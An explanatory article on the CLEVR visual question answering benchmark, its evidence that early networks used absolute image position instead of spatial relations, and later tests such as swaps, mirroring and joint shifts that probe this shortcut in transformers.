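# Absolute position and spatial relations in neural networks: the CLEVR finding and its tests on transformers

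## What is CLEVR, and which networks were tested on it?

CLEVR is a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solids, with questions about them. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues at Stanford University and Facebook AI Research published it in December 2016 as a test for neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples). They ran six question-answering systems on it and concluded that the convolutional and recurrent networks of the day had not learned what "left of" or "behind" means. In their view, the networks relied on absolute position, which is where an object lies in the image frame regardless of what else is in the picture.

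### Why the authors wanted an artificial test

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the free-form version of the task. Crowd workers wrote questions about photographs that a "smart robot" would probably fail to answer, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and ten other workers answered each one. Nearly 90% of the answers were a single word, so most systems at the time chose from a list of frequent answers.

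Many of those answers turned out to be easy to guess from the question. When Agrawal and colleagues gave a network the question without the photograph, it still scored 48.76%, while their best system scored 57.75% with both. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 37.54%. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". The workers could also see the picture when they wrote their questions, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none, so answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

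Goyal and colleagues kept the photographs and, for each question, looked for a second, similar picture that made a different answer correct. Johnson and colleagues replaced photographs with an artificial world, partly because of bias and partly because a wrong answer about a photograph is hard to diagnose. The network may have failed to recognise an object, reasoned badly or lacked some common knowledge. In an artificial world, researchers know where every object is and which steps lead to the answer, so they can sort the errors. The name CLEVR refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues also warned against treating a high score as the goal, because a hand-written program with knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on the test and be of no use on real pictures.

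### The images and the questions

Each image shows between three and ten objects on a plain ground. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, either large or small, in shiny "metal" or matte "rubber" and one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible appearances. The generating program picks the objects and their positions at random, shifts the camera and lights slightly between images, and renders the scene with the 3D software Blender. According to *CLEVR Image Generation*, the guide to the released code, the default image measures 320 by 240 pixels, and at least 100 pixels of each object must be visible.

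CLEVR contains 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct. Johnson and colleagues set aside 70,000 images for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. A little over a third of the questions ask for an attribute of one object (its size, colour, material or shape), about a quarter ask for a count, and 13% ask whether something exists. The rest compare two counts or the attributes of two objects.

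The questions come from 90 *question families*. Each family has a template for the reasoning steps and an average of four templates for the wording, with blanks for details such as colours, shapes and directions. To make a question, the generator fills in the blanks and works out the answer from its own description of the scene. It rejects "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if several cubes lie to the right of the sphere, because "the cube" could mean any of them. It also rejects the question if the scene has only one cube, because mentioning the sphere is then unnecessary.

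This second check ensures that the whole question is needed to identify the cube, but a system can sometimes answer correctly without identifying it. In one of the CLEVR paper's examples, the question is about the colour of the cube behind the cylinder, and both cubes in the scene are brown. In other scenes, a system can find the cube without locating the sphere because it is the only cube in the right half of the picture. The paper's analysis of absolute position deals with these scenes.

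Finally, the generator discards questions until the answers within each family are about equally common. This balancing worked for questions about attributes. In the conference version by Johnson and colleagues, a network that received only the question scored 50% on size, 13% on colour, 51% on material and 33% on shape, which is what guessing among two, eight, two and three options would give. The balancing worked less well for existence questions, where the same network scored 61% and a fixed answer scored 50%, and for counting questions, where the scores were 42% and 35%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that a question's length is a clue to its answer, because a question about a "large red cube" sets more conditions than one about a "red cube", so "no" is more often right. The fair baseline for these two kinds of question is therefore the network that never saw the image.

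### A question as a program

Every question comes with a *functional program*, a chain of elementary steps that a computer can run on the scene description to get the answer. For "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" the program has eight steps:

| Step | Function | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | all objects in the image |
| 2 | filter colour: yellow | the yellow objects |
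| 3 | filter shape: sphere | the yellow spheres |
| 4 | unique | the one yellow sphere |
| 5 | relate: right | every object to the right of that sphere |
| 6 | filter shape: cube | the cubes among those objects |
| 7 | unique | the one cube |
| 8 | query colour | the colour of that cube |

The cube is the *subject* and the yellow sphere is the *reference object*. Only step 5 uses location. Its function, "relate", takes one object and one direction and returns every object that lies in that direction from the first. Longer questions chain several such steps, such as a question about a cylinder to the left of a brown metal object that is to the left of a large sphere. Other questions have two parallel branches, and only the objects that satisfy both are kept.

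In the CLEVR paper's experiments, the networks never ran these programs. They learned from images, questions and answers, and were scored only on their final answers. A correct colour therefore does not prove that a network did anything like step 5. Researchers can use the programs afterwards to sort the questions, for instance by how many times "relate" occurs in their programs.

### What "left", "right", "behind" and "in front" mean in CLEVR

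In ordinary English these words depend on the viewpoint and the context as well as on where the objects are. Johnson and colleagues tried to write questions that respected this, found it difficult, and settled for a geometrical definition. They take the direction in which the camera points and project it onto the ground plane, which gives a "behind" direction *d*. If *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the positions of two objects on the ground, then

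A is behind B exactly when *p*(A) · *d* > *p*(B) · *d*,

or in words, when A lies further along the "behind" direction than B does. With the inequality reversed, A is in front of B. "Left" and "right" work in the same way, along the ground direction that runs across the camera's view.

The definition is looser than common usage because it ignores which way an object faces and how far apart the two objects are. A cylinder at the far left of the scene counts as "behind" a cube at the far right even if it is only slightly deeper in the scene. But the definition always requires two objects, which makes it stricter than common usage. A sphere near the right edge of the picture is still to the left of a cube that is even nearer the edge, and information about the sphere alone cannot establish this relation.

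To avoid borderline cases, CLEVR's creators kept a small horizontal and vertical margin between the centres of any two objects in the image. *CLEVR Image Generation* instead describes the margin as a minimum left-right and front-back distance along the ground. The two are not quite equivalent. Perspective draws distant objects towards the middle of the picture, so two objects at different depths can in principle have opposite left-to-right orders on the ground and in the image.

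### The parts the networks were made of

A *convolutional neural network* (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. Early filters typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of these features. The output is a coarse grid, with a list of numbers in each cell describing that part of the image. In the common ResNet design, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, the grid gets coarser and the lists longer from one stage to the next, until a last step averages the lists across all cells into a single list, or *vector*, for the whole image.

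A *long short-term memory network* (LSTM) processes a sentence one word at a time, carrying a memory from each word to the next. Learned "gates" control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new word to add and how much to pass on. The state after the last word is a vector representing the whole question. Because the memory depends on word order, this vector can differ between "the cube left of the sphere" and "the sphere left of the cube".

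*Spatial attention* gives a system a way to weight some parts of the image more heavily than others, depending on the question. CLEVR's authors took their version from Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*. Let *q* be the question vector and *v*<sub>i</sub> the vector for cell *i* of the grid. A small network computes a score for each cell from *v*<sub>i</sub> and *q*, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into positive weights *w*<sub>i</sub> that add up to one. The system then forms the weighted sum of the cells and adds it to the question:

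*u* = *q* + Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>

The result *u* can replace *q* in a second round. Yang and colleagues give the example question "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle". The first round spreads its weight over the bicycle, the basket and the things in it, and the second concentrates on the dogs. They found no further gain from a third round.

### The six systems

Johnson and colleagues rebuilt and tested six methods that they considered representative of those then in use. Two of the six ignore the image.

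| System | Question | Image | How the two combine | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-type mode | type only | none | – | 41.8% |
| LSTM | LSTM vector | none | – | 46.8% |
| CNN+BoW | average of word vectors | one vector, 2,048 numbers | placed end to end | 48.4% |
| CNN+LSTM | LSTM vector | one vector, 2,048 numbers | placed end to end | 52.3% |
| CNN+LSTM+MCB | LSTM vector | one vector, 2,048 numbers | compressed products | 51.4% |
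| CNN+LSTM+SA | LSTM vector | 14×14 grid, 1,024 numbers per cell | spatial attention | 68.5% |

People scored 92.6%, on 5,500 test questions with a majority vote among three crowd workers for each.

"Q-type mode" gives the most frequent training answer for each type of question. It reaches 41.8% accuracy without using the image because a large share of CLEVR questions have only two possible answers. The LSTM system passes its question vector to a small classifier, so its accuracy shows how well questions can be answered from their wording alone.

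CNN+BoW follows *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering* (2015), whose system did nearly as well as much more elaborate ones on questions about photographs. "BoW" stands for "bag of words", because the system averages the vectors of the words and loses their order. "What size is the cube left of the sphere?" and "What size is the sphere left of the cube?" produce the same average, so the system cannot tell the subject of the spatial relation from the reference object, however well it represents the scene.

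CNN+LSTM fixes this by using an LSTM for the question. The MCB system changes how the question and image vectors are combined. In *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016) argued that concatenating two vectors captures too little of how they relate, and that every number in one should be multiplied by every number in the other. With 2,048 numbers in each vector, a classifier over 3,000 answers would need about 12.5 billion parameters, so they devised a way to compress the products into 16,000 numbers without computing them all. Their system won the 2016 VQA challenge on real images, but it also used spatial attention. The version tested on CLEVR did not, and it performed no better than CNN+LSTM.

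All four image systems took their features from the same CNN, a 101-layer ResNet, which is a type of network that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced. The CNN had learned to classify ImageNet photographs by their contents. Johnson and colleagues did not train it further on CLEVR, so the systems could only learn to use its features better.

Only CNN+LSTM+SA received those features as a grid. The other three got the output of the final averaging step, which obscures what was where in the image. Even on questions about the colour of a single object, CNN+LSTM+SA scored 81% and each of the other three scored 32%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because CNN+LSTM+SA also had the grid, with 98 times as many numbers describing each image, and no system tested had the grid without attention.

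The CLEVR paper reports no results for a system that assembles its steps to suit the question, as a functional program does. The researchers tried a dynamic module network, which builds a separate network for each question out of small components. Its rules for parsing English were written for the shorter questions people ask about photographs. They failed on 28.9% of a sample of CLEVR questions, compared with 7.8% of a sample from the VQA dataset, so the researchers left the network out.

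## How did the CLEVR study find that networks relied on absolute position?

The claim that networks relied on absolute position comes from one short analysis in the CLEVR paper. Johnson and colleagues used the functional programs to find the questions that a system could answer from absolute position alone, excluded them, and looked at how the scores changed. They did not train a new network or render new images for this analysis.

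### A second meaning for "left of"

Johnson and colleagues replaced the "relate" step, which finds the objects on a given side of the reference object, with one that ignores the reference object and returns everything in the matching half of the image. Let *x* be an object's horizontal position, from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right edge. For a reference object R, the two versions of "left of R" are roughly:

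- original: all objects with *x* < *x*(R)
- altered: all objects with *x* < 0.5

The altered step is a *half-image rule*, which replaces "left of the sphere" with "in the left half of the image". "In front of" becomes "in the bottom half", and the other directions follow the same pattern. This is only approximate because the original step measures position along the ground, not in the image.

The researchers ran each question's program with the altered step. If the answer stayed the same, they classed the question as needing only "absolute spatial reasoning". Their example question is about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. The bottom half of the image contains only one purple cube, so a system can find it without locating the sphere.

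To show how the sorting works, the table applies the question "What colour is the cube left of the red sphere?" to three made-up scenes and gives the value of *x* for each object.

| Scene | Red sphere | Blue cube | Green cube | Original program | Altered program | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 | blue | blue | set aside |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | blue | finds no cube | stays |
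| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | blue | finds both cubes | stays |

In scene 1, the blue cube is the only cube to the left of the sphere and the only one in the left half. In scene 2, the blue cube is still to the left of the sphere but has crossed the midline, so the left half contains no cube. In scene 3, the sphere is in the left half and the green cube lies between it and the midline, so the left half contains more than one cube and the altered program cannot identify the one the question refers to.

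Apart from small effects of perspective, the half-image rule can fail on an attribute query with one relation by finding no cube or several, but not by finding only a wrong one. If the reference object is in the right half, everything in the left half is also to its left, so the rule finds the correct cube or none. If the reference object is in the left half, the rule finds the correct cube and perhaps others.

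Existence and counting questions are different. If the altered program changes the yes-or-no answer to "Are there any cubes left of the sphere?", the new answer is wrong, and so is a changed count. A system that strictly followed the half-image rule would therefore score zero on the existence and counting questions that remain.

### The scores before and after

Johnson and colleagues limited the analysis to chain-structured questions, in which the result of one relation feeds into the next. They plotted accuracy against the number of spatial relations, from zero to three, first for all these questions and then excluding those a network could answer using absolute position.

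When they included all the questions, CNN+LSTM+SA, the system with spatial attention, did significantly worse on questions with at least one relation than on questions with none. The number of relations made little difference to the other systems, most of which had little accuracy to lose. The conference version of the paper gives these scores for questions with one relation and for chains of two, before any exclusion:

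| System | Attribute query, one relation | Attribute query, chain of two | Count, one relation | Count, chain of two | Existence, one relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-type mode | 36% | 36% | 40% | 41% | 53% |
| LSTM (text only) | 37% | 36% | 50% | 49% | 66% |
| CNN+BoW | 50% | 48% | 42% | 44% | 58% |
| CNN+LSTM | 49% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 65% |
| CNN+LSTM+MCB | 50% | 47% | 50% | 45% | 60% |
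| CNN+LSTM+SA | 93% | 92% | 55% | 55% | 72% |

After the exclusion, CNN+LSTM+SA did significantly worse on attribute queries. No system beat the text-only LSTM on counting questions, and none beat Q-type mode, which always gives the most frequent answer, on existence questions. The paper plots these results as curves without printing the values, so it gives no exact figure for the drop on attribute queries.

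The counting result is weak evidence about spatial relations. CNN+LSTM+SA was only five or six points ahead of the text-only LSTM before the exclusion, and it scored 52% on counting questions overall. A system that counts badly will often get "How many cubes are left of the sphere?" wrong even if it can tell which cubes are to the left.

The existence result is hard to interpret without the exact scores. Guessing would score about as well as a fixed answer, while following the half-image rule would score far lower. Johnson and colleagues write only that no system did better than the fixed answer, which is consistent with either.

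Most of the evidence for reliance on absolute position therefore comes from the attribute queries, and only CNN+LSTM+SA answered those well enough for a large drop in accuracy to be possible. The paper's conclusion is about "models" in general, but its evidence mainly concerns this one system.

### How could the same system score 93%?

Johnson and colleagues report that CNN+LSTM+SA scored 93% on attribute queries with one spatial relation and 92% on those with a chain of two. Taken alone, these scores suggest that the model learned what "left of" means.

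The half-image rule can account for part of this, because it often gives the right answer and is not much harder to apply to longer chains. The altered step ignores its input, so only the last relation in a chain affects which objects the chain returns. For example, "What colour is the cube to the right of the cylinder behind the green sphere?" becomes a question about the cube in the right half of the image, wherever the cylinder and the green sphere are.

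A system that had mastered spatial relations could produce the same pattern. *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) tested later networks on a related task, locating the object that a phrase describes. Accuracy fell slightly when the phrase included one spatial relation, but changed little with two or three. The researchers took this as a sign that a network that has grasped spatial reasoning can apply it repeatedly. Level scores across longer chains therefore don't show whether a network has mastered spatial relations or relies on absolute position.

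Questions with two parallel branches are somewhat more informative. On attribute queries, CNN+LSTM+SA scored 74% when the question had two branches and 92% when it was a chain with the same number of relations. One example in the paper asks about cubes that are to the right of a sphere and to the left of a red thing. Under the half-image rule, such a cube would have to be in both halves of the picture, so a network using the rule should do worse on at least some branching questions. Johnson and colleagues offer another explanation, that the system has to carry out two subtasks in parallel and then combine the results.

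Another, simpler reason for high scores is that many questions do not require the system to work out every reference. To measure this, the researchers defined a question's *effective question* as the shortest pruned version of its program that still gives the right answer for the image. They worked outwards from the innermost step, replacing each step's input with the whole scene and rerunning the shortened program.

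Their supplement works through "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for an image with a small brown cube in front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back:

1. The full program finds the large cube and returns "brown".
2. Without the word "cylinder", the program looks for a cube that is behind something. It still finds only the large cube.
3. Without "behind", it finds both cubes. Both are brown, so the answer is still "brown".
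4. Without "cube", it takes in all three objects and returns both brown and grey, which is wrong.

The effective question is therefore "What color is the cube?", which has four steps instead of the original seven. Shortened questions can be ambiguous, so the researchers let the program continue with several objects instead of stopping with an error. They describe this looser treatment for effective questions but do not say whether they also used it for the half-image analysis. If they did not, the supposedly hard questions would still have included some that need no spatial relation, such as one with two brown cubes in the relevant half.

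Longer questions can be simplified even more. One of the paper's questions has three spatial relations and asks for the shape of a large object to the left of a particular large blue cylinder. Two other objects help to identify that cylinder. In the image, every large object to the left of any cylinder is itself a cylinder, so a system can answer "cylinder" without working out which blue cylinder the question means. This shortens the program from 17 steps to 7.

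Accuracy on attribute queries appeared unrelated to the number of steps in the original question, but it fell for every system as the effective question got longer. This helps explain the 92% accuracy on chains of two relations, since some of those questions effectively needed only one relation and others needed none.

### The missing share of questions

How badly CNN+LSTM+SA did on the questions that stayed depends partly on how many stayed. It got 7% of the attribute queries with one relation wrong. Suppose that all these errors were on questions that stayed, and that *s* is the share that stayed. Its accuracy on them would then be

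1 − 0.07 / *s*

and this is the lowest it could be. If half of the questions stayed, the system got at least 86% of them right. If a quarter stayed, it got at least 72% right, and if a tenth stayed, at least 30%. The text-only LSTM scored 37% on attribute queries with one relation. It would be hard to argue that a system with 86% on the remaining questions had learned nothing about spatial relations, but easy if its score were close to 37%.

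Johnson and colleagues give no figure for this share in the paper or its supplement. Neither do Desta, Chen and Kornuta (2018), who reproduced most of the CLEVR systems with similar scores in *Object-based reasoning in VQA*, or Kuhnle and Copestake (2019), who compared several systems on spatial statements in *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?* *Visual Question Answering From Another Perspective* (2022), which adapted CLEVR to test questions about rotated views, reports that 44 of the 90 question templates have spatial relations. That indicates how common the relations are, but not how many of the resulting questions a system could answer from absolute position.

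### Were the remaining questions harder for other reasons?

The exclusion affects both whether the half-image rule works and how far apart the objects tend to be. With the red sphere at 0.70, a cube that the rule finds is at least 0.20 of the image width from the sphere, while a cube that it misses, as in scene 2, is closer than that. The attention system's grid has 14 cells across the image, so 0.20 is less than three cells. A system that used relative position, but imprecisely, would also do worse on these closer pairs.

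When the reference object is in the left half, as in scene 3, the remaining questions are about scenes with at least one additional cube between the reference object and the midline. The system then has to choose between similar objects on either side of the reference object, which is another possible source of errors.

The remaining questions also depend more on finding the reference object. Some other CLEVR questions require this too, but link the two objects by a shared attribute instead of by location. To answer "What color is the cube that is the same size as the sphere?", a system must find the sphere and use its size, but doesn't need to judge left or right. CNN+LSTM+SA scored 78% on attribute queries of this type. According to the supplement, accuracy on questions with a shared attribute also fell as the effective question got longer. Some of the drop on spatial questions could therefore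 come from a general difficulty with using one object to find another.

The exclusion also removes some existence questions that a system can answer without using absolute position. If a scene contains no green cubes, the answer to "Are there any green cubes left of the sphere?" is "no" under both versions of the program, so the question is excluded. A system only has to detect that there are no green cubes to answer it. Excluding such questions can lower a system's score even if it never used the half-image rule.

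The text-only LSTM provides some evidence that this matters. It scored 66% on existence questions with one relation, compared with 53% for Q-type mode, but it lost that lead after the exclusion, when no system beat Q-type mode. The LSTM never received an image, so it cannot have relied on where objects were. Its lead probably disappeared because the exclusion removed the questions about objects missing from the scene, and with them much of the link between a question's length and the answer "no".

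The wording of spatial questions can also cause errors that have little to do with location. Kuhnle and Copestake trained several networks to judge whether statements about pictures of flat, coloured shapes were true. FiLM, a newer network than the six in the CLEVR paper, scored about 66% on statements such as "A square is above a circle" and 95% on ones such as "A red shape is above a blue shape". Both kinds of statement use the same relation, so the difference must come from how they identify the objects. The other networks showed comparable differences.

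The same study also gives Johnson and colleagues some support. On statements of the form "X is to the left of Y", stacked attention, the method CNN+LSTM+SA was based on, did at most five points better than a network that simply combined CNN and LSTM vectors. Kuhnle and Copestake did not separate the statements that could be judged by absolute position, so their result suggests a weakness with spatial language but does not show what the network did instead.

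### What would have confirmed the cause

Johnson and colleagues compared scores on different questions about different scenes, rather than moving an object and asking the same question again. Scenes 1 and 2 in the table show what such an experiment could look like. The blue cube moves from 0.30 to 0.60 and everything else stays in place. The correct answer is "blue" in both scenes, but the half-image rule works only in scene 1. If a system answered correctly before the move and often failed after it, that would be much stronger evidence that it relied on the cube's absolute position.

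The researchers could also have looked at the wrong answers. Suppose three cubes are to the left of a sphere and two are in the left half of the image. A system that follows the half-image rule will answer "two", while one that is just bad at counting will make more varied errors. The paper reports how often the systems were right on the remaining questions, but not whether their wrong answers matched those of the altered programs.

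A later result also shows why one trained system may not be enough to judge a whole design. The CLEVR paper found that CNN+LSTM+SA scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when asked whether two objects had the same colour, size, material or shape. The paper suggested that the system's attention could not cover two objects at once. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, retrained the system and also tried a version with a more powerful final classifier. The retrained system scored between 50% and 56% on these comparisons, and the version with the new classifier scored between 70% and 72%. Both used the same attention mechanism, so it cannot have been the only obstacle. Spatial relations also involve two objects, and the failure on them may also have depended on details such as the final classifier.

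### "Relied on" and "memorised"

In the results section of the CLEVR paper, Johnson and colleagues write that the scores "suggest that models have not learned the semantics of spatial relationships". In the closing discussion, they drop the "suggest" and add that the models were "instead relying on absolute image position". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The drop in accuracy shows that the attention system did not apply the relations reliably, but Johnson and colleagues inferred that it used absolute position instead.

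Later summaries differ in how strongly they state the finding. In their 2017 paper, Johnson and colleagues wrote that current systems "do not learn to reason about spatial relationships", without mentioning absolute position. Desta and colleagues wrote that the CLEVR study had found that the models had not learned the semantics of spatial reasoning "at all". The original paper does not make so strong a claim, and the 93% on questions with one relation is consistent with partial learning.

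None of these authors wrote that the networks memorised positions, which would mean storing where particular objects were in the training images. Such memory would be of little use on CLEVR, where the generating program places objects at random and the test images are new. The half-image rule does not require it and can be applied to new scenes.

The CLEVR paper uses the word "memorizing" about combinations of colour and shape, not position. Johnson and colleagues trained the systems on images in which cubes had four of the eight colours and cylinders had the other four, then tested them on images with the colours swapped. When asked for the colour of a cube or cylinder, CNN+LSTM+SA dropped from 85% to 51%. They did not run a similar experiment on position, which could have trained a system on images in which red spheres appear only on the left and tested it on images in which they appear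 on the right.

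## How well can a model do from absolute position alone, and which tests expose it?

A made-up case with two objects shows how well a model can do with the half-image rule. Objects X and Y have horizontal positions *x* and *y*, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 at the left edge of the image and 1 at the right edge. The question is always "Is X left or right of Y?", so X is the subject and Y is the reference object. The right answer is "left" when *x* < *y*. Objects in real images are not spread this evenly, so the percentages below illustrate the problem and do not describe any real test.

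### What the subject's position is worth

The half-image rule gives "left" when *x* < 0.5 and "right" otherwise. In half of all scenes, X and Y are on opposite sides of the midline, and the rule is always right. In the other half they are on the same side. X is then equally likely to be to the left or to the right of Y, so the rule is right half the time. Its accuracy is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, or 75%.

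Knowing exactly where X is does not help. Y lies to the left of X with probability *x* and to the right with probability 1 − *x*. The best a model can do without information about Y is to choose the likelier answer, which is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). This is 1 when X is at either edge and falls in a straight line to 0.5 at the midline, so its average is

∫₀¹ max(*x*, 1 − *x*) d*x* = ¾.

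"Left" is the more likely answer whenever *x* < 0.5, so the best strategy based on X alone is the half-image rule. A model that scores more than 75% in this case must be using some information about Y.

The limit depends on the layout. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tested models on drawings that include rows of three objects at fixed points, with questions about two of the three. If the subject of the question is at the left point, it is always to the left of the other object, and if it is at the right point, it is always to the right. A model that knows only the subject's position has to guess when the subject is in the middle, so it can answer (1 + 1 + ½) / 3, or 83%, of the left-right questions correctly.

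On some photographs the rule is almost perfect. The What'sUp benchmark includes pictures of a small object beside a chair, an armchair or a table. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) used an object detector in *Discarded or Unreachable?* and found that the furniture is always near the centre, between 48% and 52% of the way across. The small object's side of the image matches the published label in 101 of 102 pairs of left and right photographs, and the remaining pair has its labels the wrong way round.

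On such photographs, the half-image rule is a *shortcut*, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In their small example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image, because each shape always appeared in its own two corners. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

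### What a table of both positions is worth

A model can also use both positions without comparing them. Suppose it divides the line into *k* equal bins and has memorised one answer for every combination of a bin for X and a bin for Y. If the objects are in different bins, the memorised answer is always right. If they share a bin, which happens with probability 1/*k*, the table has only one answer for both possible orders and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

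(1 − 1/*k*) + ½ × 1/*k* = 1 − 1/(2*k*).

With two bins this is 75%, the same as for the half-image rule. With 14 bins it is 96.4%, and with 50 it is 99%.

The image grid of CNN+LSTM+SA also has 14 columns, so a table covering every pair of columns would have 196 entries. Each of CLEVR's 70,000 training images has at least three objects, and so at least three pairs, which gives an average of more than a thousand pairs per entry. A network could plausibly learn such a table from that many examples. The entry for "X in column 3, Y in column 9" is the same for cubes and spheres, so the network would not need to memorize where particular objects had been.

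High accuracy therefore cannot show whether a model compares positions or has memorised a table. The errors may not show it either, because a model that compares positions but represents them only to the nearest column makes its mistakes on the same scenes as the table, those with both objects in one column.

### Four strategies under four tests

Researchers can learn more by changing the scene or the question and testing the model again. Song and colleagues use two changes that should each reverse the answer. A *location swap* exchanges the positions of the two objects without changing the question. In a *role reversal*, the image stays the same, but "Is X left or right of Y?" becomes "Is Y left or right of X?" *Paired consistency* is the share of pairs in which the model answers correctly both before and after the change.

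In the made-up case, both changes have the same effect on each strategy, because either one puts the subject where the reference object was. If the objects are on opposite sides, the half-image rule is right both times. If they are on the same side, it gives the same answer twice and is wrong once, so its paired consistency is 50%. The table fails only when both objects share a bin, so its paired consistency is 1 − 1/*k*, or 92.9% with 14 bins. A fixed answer is right exactly once in every pair. Song and colleagues saw this pattern in several text-only language models, which nearly always answered "left" or "above" and scored 50% on accuracy and 0% on paired consistency.

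The table below adds three more tests. It assumes that the memorised table gives "left" whenever both objects are in the same bin.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Paired consistency | Image mirrored | Objects swap roles | Both objects shift so that X crosses the midline | Places never used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | 50% | 0% | same answer | same answer | same answer | no better than before |
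| Half-image rule | 75% | 50% | answer reverses | reverses only if the objects are on opposite sides | answer reverses | still works as before |
| Table with *k* bins | 1 − 1/(2*k*) | 1 − 1/*k* | reverses unless the objects share a bin | reverses unless the objects share a bin | same answer, unless the objects share a bin before or after | has no entry |
| True comparison | 100% | 100% | answer reverses | answer reverses | same answer | still right |

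#### Mirroring

A mirror image turns *x* into 1 − *x* and *y* into 1 − *y*. The right answer reverses, and so does the answer from the half-image rule, because the subject moves to the other half. If researchers mirror only the images that a model got right, a model that uses this rule will therefore get every mirror image right too, just as a model that compares the objects would. Mirroring can expose a model that gives a fixed answer, but it cannot distinguish the half-image rule from a comparison.

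#### Swaps

Swapping X and Y can distinguish the half-image rule from a comparison of their positions, but only when both objects are on the same side of the midline. If X is at 0.3 and Y at 0.6, the rule gives "left" before the swap and "right" after it, just as a comparison does. If X is at 0.1 and Y at 0.4, the rule gives "left" both times. The rule will therefore look consistent on a test set in which most pairs straddle the midline.

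What'sUp shows that the choice of question can matter too. Two photographs show a cup and a chair, with the cup to the left of the chair in one and to the right in the other. The half-image rule gets both right when the question is about the cup. When the question is "Is the chair left or right of the cup?", the subject is the chair, which is near the centre and moves by less than 1% of the image width between the two photographs. Unless the chair crosses the midline, the rule gives the same answer for both photographs and gets one wrong.

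A failed swap also has several possible causes. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that the model may be answering from the subject's absolute position, but it may also have failed to locate the objects or to work out which one the question is about. The overall consistency score does little to separate these causes. A model that compares the two objects but gives the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time has the same 75% accuracy as the half-image rule, and its paired consistency is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, compared with 50% for the rule.

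Scoring opposite-side and same-side pairs separately distinguishes the half-image rule from the error-prone comparison much more clearly. The half-image rule has a paired consistency of 100% for objects on opposite sides and 0% for objects on the same side, while the error-prone comparison has 56% for both. Real models may fall somewhere in between because objects on the same side tend to be closer together, which was also a problem with CLEVR's filter. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the gap between objects across the two kinds of pairs.

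#### Joint shifts

Moving X and Y by the same amount in the same direction keeps the gap between them constant. If X moves from 0.2 to 0.7 and Y from 0.4 to 0.9, X is still to the left of Y. Comparing their positions gives "left" both times, but the half-image rule, which uses only the half of the image X is in, changes from "left" to "right".

Moving both objects together also exposes the rule on many pairs that are on opposite sides of the midline. If X is at 0.3 and Y at 0.6, moving both by 0.3 takes X across the midline and leaves the right answer unchanged. Any two objects less than half an image width apart can be moved together within the frame to put the subject in either half. In the made-up case, three quarters of all pairs are that close, whereas a swap exposes the rule on only half of all pairs. The remaining quarter cannot expose it, because objects that far apart are always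 on opposite sides.

A model that always gives the same answer passes the shift test, so the test needs to be combined with one in which the right answer changes, such as a swap.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used a joint shift to study what models represent internally. They drew three squares in a row and moved the whole row sideways, so that the rightmost square in one image was exactly where the leftmost square was in the other. A model can't determine from absolute position alone whether a square at that spot is first or last in its row.

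Some shifts change the order of the objects. In one experiment, Cui, Yang and colleagues left the image unchanged and shifted the *position code*, the numbers a transformer uses to locate each patch of the image, by half the width of the grid. Columns that went past one edge came back at the other. Two objects on the same side of the image keep their order under this shift, but two on opposite sides swap. In the made-up case, the shift would reverse every answer from the half-image rule and half of the answers from a true comparison, so a high rate of changed answers would not show which of the two a model used.

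#### Places never used in training

The main way to test for a memorised table without looking inside the model is to use new positions. The table has no entry for these, but comparing the positions still works. The half-image rule does as well on this test as on any ordinary one, because it needs only to know which side of the image the subject is on.

How much a test reveals depends on exactly what is new in it. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) trained small transformers on one-dimensional images with ten positions. Two objects can occupy ten positions in 45 ways if their order is ignored, so a complete table of position pairs would be small and would make no errors. One test used familiar pairs of objects in arrangements that were new for that pair, which can show that a network has not memorised where those two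 objects were. But the training images arranged each pair at random, so the same two positions had probably occurred with other objects, and a table that ignores what the objects are could still pass.

A stricter test would keep certain combinations of positions out of training for all objects. A network might still fill a small gap in its table from neighbouring entries, and the result would usually be right. Leaving out a whole region, such as all scenes with both objects in the right-hand quarter, would make this harder. If a model then failed, researchers would still need to check that it could recognise single objects in that region, because it has to locate both objects before it can compare their positions.

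### Storing positions is different from failing to compare them

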